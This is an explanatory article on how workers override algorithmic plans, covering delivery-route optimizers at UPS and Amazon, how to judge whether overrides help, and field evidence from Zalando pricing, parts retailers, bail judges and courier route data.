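# What worker overrides of algorithmic plans reveal about human correction of AI

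## What does it mean to override an algorithmic plan?

An algorithmic plan is a set of instructions that software computes for a worker to carry out. It may specify the sequence of a van driver's stops, the box a packer uses for an order, or the next load a truck driver hauls. A worker overrides the plan when they know what it prescribes and choose to do something else. For example, a driver may see the next stop on the screen but go to another customer first.

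Many employers use software that gives workers instructions. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarizes a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers. The share whose firms have such tools was 90% in the United States, 69% on average across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 25% in Japan. The definition is broad enough to include a program that allocates work schedules, and the tools need not involve AI.

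Logistics workers have corrected machine-made plans daily, on a large scale and with measured outcomes, so their work is relevant to how people correct AI. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that gives each of the parcel company's 55,000 American drivers a computed route every day. Each driver makes 140 to 160 stops, so drivers can follow or depart from a plan roughly eight million times a day, and their handheld computers record where each delivery is made. People who supervise AI agents (AI systems that plan and carry out many-step tasks on their own) face a similar choice, but they have been making it for a much shorter time.

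### How software makes a route

A route plan starts from data about the stops. *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (Cook, Held and Helsgaun, 2022) uses 6,112 routes, averaging 148 stops each, that Amazon released for a research competition. The data for each stop include its map coordinates, the estimated travel time to every other stop on the route, the package sizes and sometimes a delivery time window. Amazon also considers past weather and traffic, according to *Optimizing your delivery route* (Amazon Flex, 2025), a guide for independent contractors who deliver through its Flex program.

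A program called an optimizer, or solver, then searches for a good order of stops. It needs a measure of "good", and that measure is the objective function: the quantity that the optimizer makes as small or as large as possible. UPS minimizes a cost with four parts:

total cost = travel + waiting + lateness penalties + position penalties

Travel covers the driver's time and mileage. Waiting is the time a driver spends at an address before the delivery window opens. The position penalties apply when a route puts a customer earlier or later in the sequence than a preferred range, which UPS first worked out from its delivery history. These penalties are meant to keep a driver's day familiar. UPS also raised the penalty for left turns and zigzagging across busy streets, because both make accidents more likely.

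Constraints are conditions a plan has to meet. For example, the driver must visit every customer, and must finish at one address and drive to the next before starting there. Some constraints are soft, meaning that the optimizer may break them but incurs a penalty for doing so. UPS treats delivery windows this way. Someone at the firm chose the penalty, so a route that looks wrong to a driver may reflect a judgment about how much a late parcel matters rather than an error.

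Most route plans are based on the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the order of visiting a list of places that takes the least total time, given the travel time between each pair. *When to Match* (2026) describes this approach as widely used in research and industry. The number of possible orders makes the problem hard to solve. It grows from six for three stops to a 259-digit number for 148 stops.

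No computer can check that many routes one by one, but solvers can rule out most of them without checking each. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* presents a round trip through all 81,998 bars and a proof that no other order would save one second. The proof relies on walking times estimated by a mapping program, so a closed footbridge would invalidate it. The computation ran from December 2024 to March 2025. There is also no general guarantee that solvers will be fast. *Exact Capacitated Vehicle Routing in Base-Two Exponential Time* (2026) lists as an open question whether any exact method can do better than a running time that roughly doubles with each added stop.

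Delivery firms have much smaller problems and much less time. UPS knows a driver's full list of addresses only once loaders have filled the van, and the driver leaves immediately. One idle minute per driver per day would cost the company $15 million a year. UPS therefore uses a heuristic, a method that finds good routes quickly without proving that they are the best. The heuristic that Cook and colleagues built starts from a more or less random route, removes three or four links, reconnects the pieces in a different order, and keeps the change if it shortens the drive without adding to the penalties for broken constraints. They tested it on 1,107 Amazon routes, minimizing only travel time. With one second of computing per route on a laptop, it found routes that were, on average, less than half a second longer than the optimum.

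When a planned van route is bad, the travel times, the addresses and the objective function are usually worth checking before the search for the shortest order. UPS's problem has more constraints and leaves more room for a poor search. Holland and colleagues concede that their heuristic misses things a person would easily notice. They also say that some drivers do better than the software, in some cases because of shortcomings in the data models.

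Workers see the finished plan on a screen. UPS drivers carry a handheld computer, and Amazon Flex contractors use a phone app. Amazon Flex (2026) announced an update in May that lets contractors switch between an itinerary, a trip overview and a map. UPS hid the algorithm's complexity to avoid intimidating planners and drivers, but this also means that a driver who dislikes the order of stops cannot easily tell whether there is a reason for it.

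### Advice, instructions and blocks

How a worker can respond to a bad plan depends on how much authority the firm has given the software. Some software only advises. Amazon Flex's *How we improve routes to optimise your delivery experience* (2026) explains that the Flex app suggests parking on the customer's side of the street. A driver who parks across the road has only declined a suggestion.

Other software issues instructions that the worker can overrule. The same app gives the driver a complete itinerary, and Amazon Flex's *How to adjust your delivery route for increased flexibility* (2024) shows how to press "Edit stop" and group the addresses differently, though the driver still has to deliver every package.

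Software can also block departures from a plan. Microsoft's *Product Scanning Confirmation* describes a warehouse program that can require pickers to scan each product before going on. A picker who needs a medium towel but scans a large one gets an error message and cannot continue. A picker with the right towel cannot continue either if its barcode is broken. In that version of the program, the picker had to contact the warehouse manager to have the check switched off.

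Medicine has names for these grades of authority and for some points between them. *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders* sorts the warnings that doctors see when they order a scan into passive alerts, which the doctor need only acknowledge; soft stops, which may require a reason before the order goes through; and hard stops, which prevent the order. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* notes that some hard stops can be overridden after a call to a pharmacist or a specialist. An employer can thus make it slightly harder to depart from a plan without forbidding it.

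How far a worker can depart from a plan depends on more than the software's design. According to Vice's *Amazon's Cost Saving Routing Algorithm Makes Drivers Walk Into Traffic*, Amazon's contracted delivery drivers had to follow the app's directions, while its gig workers could change the order of stops by hand. The two groups had different discretion, the range of departures from the plan that a worker is free to make. A firm narrows discretion by enforcing the plan, through technical blocks or discipline.

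Engineers often use a finer scale. The FAA's *Chapter 3 Automation* (2003), part of a design standard from the US aviation regulator, lists ten levels of automation. The system offers no assistance at the lowest level and acts alone at the highest. The levels in between include, in ascending order, suggesting one option, acting once a person approves, and acting unless a person vetoes the action within a limited time. A route plan ranks low on this scale, even when the firm insists on it, because the van doesn't move until the driver acts. At the veto level, the action goes ahead if the person does nothing.

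### Deviation, override and refusal

A deviation is any measured difference between the plan and what the worker did. An override is a deviation that a person chose, knowing what the plan was. A fallen tree, a misread screen or a faulty GPS signal can cause a deviation that nobody chose.

Most data sets record deviations, so researchers have to infer whether the worker chose to deviate. In *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025) studied 1.4 million package deliveries in Shanghai. They computed the quickest route themselves and compared it with the couriers' actual movements, without knowing which navigation tools the couriers had. A courier who departed from the computed route may therefore never have seen it. Li and Phillips compared planned and driven stop sequences over a year at a soft-drink company in Mexico and the United States. Martínez-de-Albéniz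 and Krigul report that 75% of deliveries in that data did not follow the prescribed order. This figure is closer to a count of overrides, but it still includes crews that had to deviate because a street was closed.

Drivers on the Amazon routes receive computed tours and adjust them on the way. The tours they drove took 12.9% longer than the shortest possible ones. Amazon did not release the tours it had given them, so the difference may come partly from the drivers' adjustments and partly from the original tours, since Amazon plans for other aims besides short travel time.

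Onlookers make the same mistake of inferring intention from deviation. According to *When Data Becomes Judgment* (2026), food delivery customers, who can track couriers on a map, tend to read any departure from the direct path as a deliberate detour. One customer saw a courier turn back and stand still, and concluded that he had slipped in someone else's order. Often an obstacle was in the way, or the platform had combined several orders into one trip, in which case the courier was following a plan the customer did not know.

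Rewriting a plan also differs from stopping it. A Flex driver may regroup the stops freely, but Amazon Flex warns that drivers who decline a whole route at the delivery station may lose eligibility for the program. A firm could do the reverse, forbidding drivers to change the sequence of stops but letting them halt when ice covers the road. The right to halt an action or a system is called stop authority, and a worker can have it without having any say over the plan.

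### Three stops on a straight road

Suppose a driver starts at position 0 on a straight road, with customers at −3, +2 and +8. Each unit of distance takes one minute, handing over a parcel takes no time, and the route ends at the last stop. An optimizer that minimizes total time picks the order −3, +2, +8, which takes 3 + 5 + 6 = 14 minutes. The driver sees this plan but prefers always to go to the nearest remaining customer. The driver therefore goes to +2 first, then −3 (five minutes away, against six for +8), then +8. This override takes 2 + 5 + 11 = 18 minutes, four more than the optimizer's plan.

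The usual measure of how far people depart from a plan is the adherence rate, the share of planned steps they follow. Compared position by position, the driver's order matches the plan only at the last of the three stops, so adherence is one in three. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul instead recompute the best route from wherever the courier has gone. From +2, the quickest way to finish is −3 and then +8, which is what the driver does. By their method, only the first stop counts as a departure, so adherence is two in three.

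Now suppose the customer at −3 doesn't get home until minute 5, and drivers do not wait at the door. A driver who follows the plan arrives at minute 3 and finds nobody. He completes the other two stops by minute 14, then drives 11 minutes back to −3 and finishes at minute 25. The driver who went to +2 first reaches −3 at minute 7, delivers the parcel, and still finishes at minute 18.

| Order of stops | Customer at −3 is home all day | Customer at −3 comes home at minute 5 |
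|---|---|---|
| Plan: −3, +2, +8 | 14 minutes | 25 minutes, with a return trip |
| Driver: +2, −3, +8 | 18 minutes | 18 minutes |

The overriding driver makes the same movements at the same times in both columns, so a GPS log would look the same for both days. But the override loses four minutes when the customer is in and saves seven when the customer is out, and the software lacks that information. If the driver knows when the customer gets home, the override uses that private information. A driver who doesn't know, and simply likes short hops, saves the seven minutes by luck and will lose four on every day when the customer is in.

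The driver's order isn't the best one given the customer's hours, either. If someone entered those hours as a delivery window, an optimizer that is allowed to schedule waiting, as UPS's is, could have the driver wait at −3 for two minutes and finish the route in 16 minutes.

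## How can one tell whether an override improved the result?

An override improves the result if the job goes better than it would have gone under the plan. The three-stop example gave both figures because it specified when the customer came home. On a real day the driver takes one route, and nobody sees how long the other would have taken. Researchers call the unseen outcome of the other choice the counterfactual, whether the person overrode the plan or followed it.

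To judge an override, one has to estimate what would have happened if the worker had followed the plan. The obvious sources for that estimate are other jobs and the planning software's own predictions. Both can give the wrong answer, and collecting more data of the same kind does not help.

### Why overridden jobs look slow

Suppose a delivery firm finds that jobs took 55 minutes on average when drivers overrode the plan and 40 minutes when they followed it. Overriding seems to cost 15 minutes. But drivers do not pick at random which plans to override. They may do so mainly when a street is blocked or a customer is hard to reach. If each overridden job would have taken 65 minutes under the plan, the overrides saved ten minutes on average. The observed gap mixes the effect of overriding with a difference in difficulty that existed anyway:

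observed gap = effect of overriding + difference in difficulty

55 − 40 = (55 − 65) + (65 − 40)

15 = −10 + 25

This distortion is selection bias, and it can also make the drivers' overrides look better than they are. If drivers override mostly on quiet days, overridden jobs will look quick even when following the plan would have been quicker.

The usual remedy is to compare jobs that are similar in number of stops, weather, time of day and whatever else the firm records. This removes only recorded differences, so it works least well for the best-justified overrides, in which the driver knows something the records don't contain.

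Randomization is a cleaner way to measure the effect of overrides. Drivers would propose overrides as usual, and the software would allow or block each one with equal probability. Because the choice doesn't depend on how hard the job is, the two groups would be equally difficult on average. In this example, the blocked jobs would average 65 minutes and the allowed ones 55, so the firm could measure the ten-minute saving without enforcing every plan.

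### Scoring a plan by its own model

Many comparisons use the software's travel-time estimates to fill in the missing outcome. But the optimizer chose the plan because it had the lowest total on those same estimates. If the solver did find the lowest total, every other order of stops scores the same or worse, regardless of actual travel times. In the three-stop example, the model estimates 14 minutes for the plan and 18 for the driver's order, even on the day when the plan actually takes 25.

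Using the driver's measured time does not fully solve this problem if the plan's time is still a prediction. Suppose two routes both actually take 60 minutes, and a model estimates each at 55 or 65 with equal probability, independently of the other. The optimizer picks the route with the lower estimate. At least one estimate is 55 three times out of four, so the chosen route's predicted time averages 57.5 minutes. A driver who takes the other route and finishes in 60 appears to have wasted 2.5 minutes on average, even though the planned route would also have taken 60. With thousands of candidate routes, the optimizer has many more chances to pick one whose time the model underestimates. The Shanghai study, in which Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul compared couriers' routes and travel times with a predicted optimum, is exposed to this bias.

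The prediction may also omit important facts about the work. *Service-Oriented Considerate Routing* uses records from a refrigerated-goods delivery firm and finds that travel distance alone predicts delivery times poorly. Predictions improve with information on which courier is driving and how much work that courier has. A model without this information may give the plan a predicted time that its courier could never achieve.

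One way to judge an override is to rate the driven route by its results. *Generating Practical Last-Mile Delivery Routes Using a Data-Informed Insertion Heuristic* uses Amazon's 2021 competition data, which label couriers' routes by practical criteria such as productivity. This avoids relying on the travel-time model, but a good label on the driven route does not show how the planned route would have gone.

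Overrides of forecasts are easier to judge than overrides of routes, because the same sales figure can be compared with both the planner's forecast and the software's, provided that the forecast did not itself change how much the shop could sell. If a planner changes a computed forecast from 100 units to 120 and customers then buy 115, the planner was off by five and the software by 15. Nobody can compare two routes this way, because only the one the driver chooses is driven. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets used this kind of comparison in *Forecast value added in demand planning* to analyse about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Human adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make a forecast worse, while downward ones usually helped, especially when large.

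### What the score leaves out

Even a correct estimate of what would have happened without the override shows only whether the override improved the outcome being measured. A driver may take four extra minutes to avoid a dangerous turn, to reach a shop before it closes for lunch, or to get a heavy parcel out of the van early. In a study that measures only time, each of these counts as a loss. Whether it is a mistake depends on how much the firm, the customer and the driver value the benefit.

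Measures that sound nearly equivalent can also lead to different conclusions. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) measured both forecast accuracy and profit at a chain of spare-parts shops, where employees could change the sales forecasts that fed an inventory algorithm. An appendix comparing products by supplier size shows that overrides raised profit more for products from large suppliers than for those from small ones, but the accuracy gains were nearly the same for both groups. A manager who looked only at accuracy would have missed the difference in profit.

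### Blocking price changes at random

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best evidence on overrides, from two experiments at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer. An algorithm sets a discount between 0% and 70% for each product in each country to maximize profit given a revenue target. Category managers, who each look after one part of the range, see the algorithm's price and can override it. They can only lower the price, and they set the same discount in every country.

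These overrides could have helped or hurt. The managers follow fashion closely and may notice a trend before it appears in the sales data. But a single discount for all countries ignores differences in demand that the algorithm takes into account. Some managers also told the researchers that they distrusted the algorithm because they could not see how it worked.

The first experiment was a 15-day pilot with 32,897 products in 12 countries. The managers' prices took effect as usual in the control group, but Zalando blocked them in the treatment group and kept the algorithm's prices. The managers did not know about the experiment, so they could not adjust their behaviour to it.

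If one pair of boots costs more, shoppers may buy a similar pair instead. If the more expensive pair were in the treatment group and its substitute in the control group, that switch would count twice in the comparison, as a lost sale in the first group and an added sale in the second. The researchers therefore grouped products into clusters with little substitution between them and assigned whole clusters at random.

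Blocking the overrides raised profit on these products by 237%. To limit its risk, however, Zalando had ranked the managers' overrides by the predicted difference in profit margin between the human and the algorithmic price, and included only the bottom half in the pilot. Because the firm already expected these overrides to do badly, the 237% is not an estimate of how managers' overrides perform in general.

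The main experiment removed that restriction. It covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, and Zalando blocked every override in the treatment group. Managers had proposed, and their superiors had approved, overrides for about 7% of the product-country combinations. Across all products, blocking had no statistically significant effect on revenue or profit. The table shows its effect on the products with an override, in the pilot and in the main experiment.

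| Effect of blocking overrides on | Pilot: overrides predicted to be worst | Main experiment: all overrides | Main experiment: worse-ranked half | Main experiment: better-ranked half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | +14% | +14% | +14% |
| Units sold | −65% | −39% | −27% | −50% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% | −21% | −51% |
| Profit | +237% | −13%, not significant | +11%, not significant | −32% |

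When Zalando blocked the better-ranked half of the overrides, profit on the affected products fell by about a third, so those overrides had been raising profit. The ranking came from the firm's own forecasts, so using it to judge the overrides would have been circular. Huelden and colleagues used it only to sort the overrides, then measured profit from actual sales.

The results of the pilot and the main experiment differ more than the paper suggests. The estimated gain from blocking overrides was 237% in the pilot but 11% for the worse-ranked half of the overrides in the main experiment, which is the group that would have qualified for the pilot. Huelden and colleagues attribute the smaller estimate's lack of statistical significance to a smaller sample. Sample size cannot explain the whole gap, because the 95% confidence interval for that estimate runs only from about −9% to +30%. Part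 of the explanation may be the base of the percentage. Among the pilot's products, average profit with the overrides in place was negative in one half of the ranking and positive in the other. These partly cancel, leaving a small base that makes any change look large in percentage terms. The pilot is therefore better evidence that blocking bad overrides helps than it is of the size of the gain.

Whether an override improved the result also depends on the measure used. In the pilot, blocking reduced revenue by 60% but raised profit, and Zalando uses its algorithm to meet a revenue target as well as to make a profit. Two weeks may also be too short to show what happens to stock that stays unsold at the higher price.

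A delivery firm could use the same design, but not the same numbers. Changing one stop alters every later arrival on the route, so the firm would have to randomize whole routes or days instead of single stops. It would also need to check for effects on other routes, such as a late van delaying the next one at the loading dock. Unlike Zalando's managers, drivers would notice that their changes were being blocked and might stop proposing them.

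No responsible firm would stop a driver from avoiding an icy hill for the sake of an experiment. The firm would have to exempt such overrides from the trial, and they would probably include many of the best ones. Like Zalando's pilot, the trial would then measure only the value of the overrides that the firm felt safe to block, which managers could easily mistake for the value of all overrides.

### Keeping products that the software would remove

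A firm can also randomize where a person's overrides take effect. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied an American car parts retailer whose merchants are corporate buyers who decide what the stores stock. The retailer introduced a tool that flagged underperforming products for removal from particular stores, and merchants could override it by keeping a flagged product on the shelf.

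George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes the experiment. The merchants rejected more than half of the tool's recommendations. For 12 months, the retailer carried out the merchants' decisions in some stores and followed the tool in others, chosen at random. Because the retailer tested both approaches on the same product, the product's general popularity could not make the merchants' decisions seem better than they were.

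On average, the merchants' overrides reduced profit by 5.77%. Overrides raised profit by more than 23% for growth-stage products, which are fairly new to the market, but lowered it for mature and declining products, which include most car parts. The average therefore reflects the retailer's mix of products as well as the merchants' judgment. With enough growth-stage products, the same merchants' overrides could have raised profit on average.

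Kesavan and Kushwaha have a plausible explanation. A new part has little sales history for the tool to use. While cars are under warranty, dealers handle the repairs and buy parts directly from manufacturers, so the retailer's data contain few signs of early demand. Manufacturers see those orders, and merchants said in interviews that they often talk to manufacturers. What merchants learn from those conversations would be private information in the strict sense. But the experiment varied whose decision counted, not what the merchants had heard, so it supports the explanation only indirectly.

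The same two researchers, with Dayton Steele, later found the opposite average effect. In their 2025 experiment at the spare-parts chain, 24 merchants reviewed forecasts for 17,476 products, and their changes went into the inventory algorithm for some products but not for others. Overrides raised profit by 4.92%. The tenth of products with the highest gross margin produced about two-thirds of the total gain, while overrides lowered profit in three of the four tenths with the lowest margins.

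In the 2020 experiment merchants overruled a finished recommendation, and in the later one they corrected a number that the algorithm then used. That may be why the effects had opposite signs, but the task and the tool also differed, and neither experiment compared the two kinds of override. Neither percentage is a reliable measure of the value of human judgment in retail, let alone in delivery.

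The appendix by Kesavan and colleagues also shows why knowing something useful is not enough to make an override useful. Call the software's forecast error ε and the merchant's adjustment η. The variance of the error after the adjustment is

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

Every adjustment adds some noise, var(η). Merchants' information helps through the last term, 2cov(ε, η), which is negative when they tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The adjusted forecast is less noisy only if cov(ε, η) is below −½ var(η). In the experiment, var(η) was about 2,361 and the covariance about −2,065, so the error variance fell by roughly 1,768. If the covariance had been −1,000, the merchants would still have tended to move forecasts in the right direction, but they would have made them noisier.

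The 2020 design is useful to a delivery firm because it tests the same plan under both rules. Many routes recur, so the firm could let the dispatcher's or driver's changes stand on randomly chosen days and follow the software on the rest. The trial should run long enough to cover uncommon events and to give people time to start using any new power. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* describes a field experiment at a pharmacy chain in which local managers received the right to set prices but began to use it only after two months. A trial as short as Zalando's would have ended before then and found no effect.

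### Comparing judges who see similar cases

When the law gives a decision to a person, researchers cannot block overrides at random, but they can compare decision-makers who receive similar cases. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, did this for bail judges, who decide whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail before trial. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. Software scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

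A simple comparison of misconduct rates would be unfair to lenient judges. A judge who releases more people will usually release riskier ones, and may do so because she places more value on liberty than the software's designers did. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, the benchmark was the misconduct rate that would have followed from releasing the 85% with the lowest risk scores:

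judge's excess misconduct = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

A judge who differs from the software only in leniency scores zero. A positive score means the judge was worse than the software at telling which defendants were risky.

The selection problem arises again here because the benchmark includes some defendants whom the judge jailed, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. The court's shift system offered a way around this. Judges worked in rotation, so defendants who arrived at comparable times were assigned to judges almost at random, and the judges' caseloads were similar on average. If a judge released nearly everyone, the misconduct rate among those released would be close to the rate for the whole group. The researchers therefore plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the judge's release rate, fitted a line and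 extended it to a release rate of 100%. By this estimate, 14.7% of all defendants would have missed court or been rearrested if all had been released. The researchers repeated the procedure for the defendants below each risk-score cutoff to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

Misconduct averaged 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than under the algorithm at the same release rates. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have done by releasing the same share of defendants at random. These estimates allow for sampling error and describe the judges as a group, because the data are too noisy to classify every individual judge with confidence. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% missed court or were rearrested, compared with an estimated 14.7% for all defendants. This implies that the jailed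 defendants were less risky on average than the released ones.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. Better and worse judges overrode it at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar in the data the software used. They also had similar years of experience and political affiliations. Police work was the only background characteristic that clearly mattered. Former officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

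Angelova and colleagues trace the difference mainly to how judges used information that the software lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and a defendant's financial resources, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) reports that after they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent felony while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points over the next few work periods. The better judges' rate stayed close to normal after such cases. This evidence about how judges decide is only suggestive, because their ways of thinking were not randomly assigned, but the differences in performance were not just luck. A judge predicted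 from the first half of her cases to be one point worse than the algorithm was, on average, 0.69 points worse in the second half.

The law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so it is less of a concern here than elsewhere that the weaker judges were pursuing some other goal. The researchers also reran the analysis with different definitions of misconduct. When they weighted each type of offence by its estimated cost to society, 91% of the judges still did worse than the algorithm. The weaker judges had not given up accuracy for racial fairness either, because the more accurate judges also tended to have smaller racial disparities.

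That defence is much harder to make for drivers, who must balance time, safety, service and their own effort, often without a rule for weighing them. A driver with slow routes may be bad at choosing routes or good at something the firm does not measure. Delivery firms also often keep drivers in familiar areas, as UPS does through its position penalties, so comparing drivers also means comparing their neighbourhoods. In how they are assigned work, dispatchers who rotate through shifts and receive whatever loads come in are closer to the bail judges. Even there, the method needs some dispatchers who accept nearly every recommendation, since their results show how the plan performs without overrides.

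The 90% figure should not be applied outside the courts. These judges generally made up their minds before the hearing from a written report, without having spoken to the defendant, and the report listed the facts the software had used plus a few others. A driver, by contrast, can see a locked gate that no one has entered into the system.

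## When do delivery drivers leave the planned route, and does it help?

Delivery crews often visit stops in a different order from the one planned, especially when they have many customers. It is harder to tell whether this helps, because researchers can usually estimate the extra distance or time but rarely see what the driver gained.

Li and Phillips (2018), in *Learning from Route Plan Deviation in Last-Mile Delivery*, analysed 55,525 routes that the soft-drink company's crews drove in Mexico and the United States. The company's software planned each route to minimize travel distance and time. Crews received the plan at the start of the route and got no further instructions on the road.

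On 75% of the routes, the crew departed from the planned order at least once. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul cite this figure as a share of deliveries, but it is a share of routes, and one swapped pair of customers is enough for a route to count. Li and Phillips therefore also measured how much of the plan the crew abandoned and how much distance that added. Their poster, *Route Plan Deviations in Last-Mile Delivery* (2018), gives the formulas, in which a link is the leg from one stop to the next:

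sequence deviation = planned links not driven ÷ all planned links

distance deviation = actual distance ÷ planned distance − 1

deviation impact = straight-line length of the driven sequence ÷ straight-line length of the planned sequence − 1

Distance deviation depends on both the streets the driver took and the order of stops. Deviation impact measures only the effect of the order.

Suppose a plan runs from the depot to shops A, B and C and back, but the crew drives the loop backwards because C closes early. The crew drives none of the four links in the planned direction, so sequence deviation is 100%, but the loop is the same length, so deviation impact is zero. Even moving a single customer to another place in a long route breaks three links.

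| | Mexico | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Routes | 7,644 | 47,881 |
| Average stops per route | 17.9 | 12.8 |
| Average route distance | 73 km | 107 km |
| Routes that departed from the planned order | 46% | 80% |
| Sequence deviation on those routes | 62% | 55% |
| Deviation impact on those routes | +12.1% | +1.7% |

How often crews deviate is a poor guide to how much farther they drive when they do. American crews left the planned route far more often than Mexican crews, but the percentage increase in distance when they did was only about a seventh as large. If road distance rose in the same proportion as straight-line distance, a deviating crew drove about two extra kilometres on an average American route and about nine on an average Mexican one.

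Li and Phillips conclude that the deviations add no economic value, but their measurements show only that the deviations add distance, as expected when the plan was chosen to keep distance short. The poster notes that companies often lack the tools to include customers' delivery windows or congestion patterns in their plans. An American crew that drives two extra kilometres to reach a shop while someone is there to take the crates has probably made a good decision. A Mexican crew that drives nine extra kilometres needs a better reason, and the data cannot show whether the crews had one.

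The 75% may also be somewhat too high. Li and Phillips removed depots and months with no recorded deviations, because they thought the records were probably wrong. If some of those crews did follow every plan, the true rate is lower.

### Which routes crews change

Li and Phillips trained models to predict whether a crew would deviate, using features of the route such as the depot, the month and the ZIP codes visited. The predictions were right for 71% of Mexican routes, whereas always predicting the more common outcome would have been right for only 54%. The improvement was smaller for American routes, where the predictions were right 84% of the time and always predicting a deviation would have been right about 80% of the time. The error rates Li and Phillips report imply that their American model correctly identified fewer than half of the routes on which crews kept to the plan.

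The most useful predictors of deviation were the number of ZIP codes on the route and the ZIP code at its centre, so deviations depend partly on location. Crews may know something about certain neighbourhoods, the software may map those neighbourhoods poorly, or crews at the same depot may share a habit.

Crews were more likely to deviate on routes with more customers, and their deviations on those routes added proportionally more distance. The higher likelihood is partly because each stop is another chance to deviate. If crews had a 5% chance of deviating at each stop, 40% of ten-stop routes and 64% of twenty-stop routes would include a deviation. The added distance is more informative because it is measured as a percentage of the route's length, so it need not grow with the number of stops.

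In *Predicting Last-Mile Delivery Route Deviations Using Machine Learning* (2025), Konovalenko, Hvattum and Iversen used neural networks on more than 20,000 routes of a Norwegian logistics company and predicted deviations 19% more accurately than existing methods. Such forecasts could help a firm give customers realistic arrival times. They don't show whether the driver was right to deviate, because deviations caused by bad habits can be just as predictable as those made for good reasons, such as a shop that always opens late.

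In *Last-mile delivery route deviations dataset*, Konovalenko and Iversen (2024) published planned and driven stop sequences from two countries, along with arrival information and delivery windows. Researchers could use these data to check whether drivers who leave the planned order miss fewer windows, a benefit that distance alone cannot show.

### The pull of the nearest stop

Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul looked more closely at how couriers choose where to go next, using six months of Shanghai records published by the logistics company Cainiao. They split a courier's day into separate routes wherever two hours passed without a delivery, since the courier might have gone back for more parcels. After they dropped routes of 20 or more stops, which their solver could not handle in reasonable time, 54,390 routes remained.

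The couriers' next move matched the quickest remaining route 47% of the time. That share fell from 65% with two packages left to below 30% with 14 or more.

Couriers did not necessarily choose worse when they had more packages left. Someone who picked the next stop at random would match the quickest route half the time with two packages left and one time in seven with seven left. With seven left, couriers matched it 32% to 39% of the time, depending on the hour, which is more than twice the rate expected by chance. With two left, they did only modestly better than chance.

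To find out what attracts couriers to a stop, Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul fitted a choice model called a multinomial logit. It gives every remaining stop a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

score = 0.50 × (optimal next stop) − 1.27 × ln(1 + distance) − 0.32 × ln(1 + time) + 0.39 × (outer edge) − 0.01 × (left side)

probability of choosing a stop = exp(its score) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all remaining stops

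The items "optimal next stop", "outer edge" and "left side" equal one if they apply and zero if they don't. The outer edge is the boundary of the area that the remaining stops cover. Distance is in kilometres and time in minutes. The coefficients are those that best fit 354,190 actual choices.

If two stops are alike except that one is the optimal next stop, the model predicts that couriers choose it 62% of the time. A closer stop can outweigh this preference. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul calculate that a rival stop becomes the more likely choice once the optimal one is 37% further away in both distance and time. Their calculation leaves out the 1 that the model adds to distance and time before taking logarithms, so it is accurate only for long trips between stops. If the rival stop is half a kilometre and ten minutes away, the optimal stop has to be about 86% further away before the courier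 prefers the rival.

Real couriers thus show a weaker form of the habit in the three-stop example, where the driver always went to the nearest customer. Couriers also preferred stops on the outer edge, and visiting those shrinks the area still to cover. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) reports that Amazon's drivers regularly group their stops by zone.

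Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul interpret the preference for nearby stops as a desire for quick wins, and cite research finding that people like to complete tasks even when a slower one would bring a greater reward. They also mention a more practical explanation, that traffic may change before the courier can benefit from a clever sequence, while a parcel delivered nearby is certain progress. Distance did matter more to couriers during the evening rush hour, when traffic is harder to predict. It also mattered more when many packages remained, and slightly less to couriers with more days on the job.

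Couriers may care more about time than the model's coefficients suggest. The model gives distance much more weight than time, which seems odd for people whose working day is limited by time. The distances came from a map, but the times were predicted using a speed model that explained about 60% of the variation in log speed on data it had not seen. Errors in a variable usually make its effect look weaker, and a closely related variable, here distance, can pick up part of the effect.

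### Are the couriers' routes really 54% slower?

Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul use two ratios to estimate what the couriers' choices cost:

route ratio = predicted time of the driven route ÷ predicted time of the optimal route

time ratio = actual time of the driven route ÷ predicted time of the driven route

The route ratio is meant to measure how much time the order of stops adds. The time ratio reflects everything that made the day slower or faster than predicted. Their product is the actual time divided by the predicted time of the optimal route. The table shows the median of each ratio as a percentage above one.

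| Routes | Number | Driven route above optimal route | Matched or beat the optimum | Actual time above predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54,390 | 54% | 6.2% | 51% |
| Short (up to nine stops) | 29,176 | 29% | 11.5% | 63% |
| Long (more than nine stops) | 25,214 | 80% | 0.2% | 44% |
| No hops under 100 metres | 14,936 | 24% | 16.7% | 37% |

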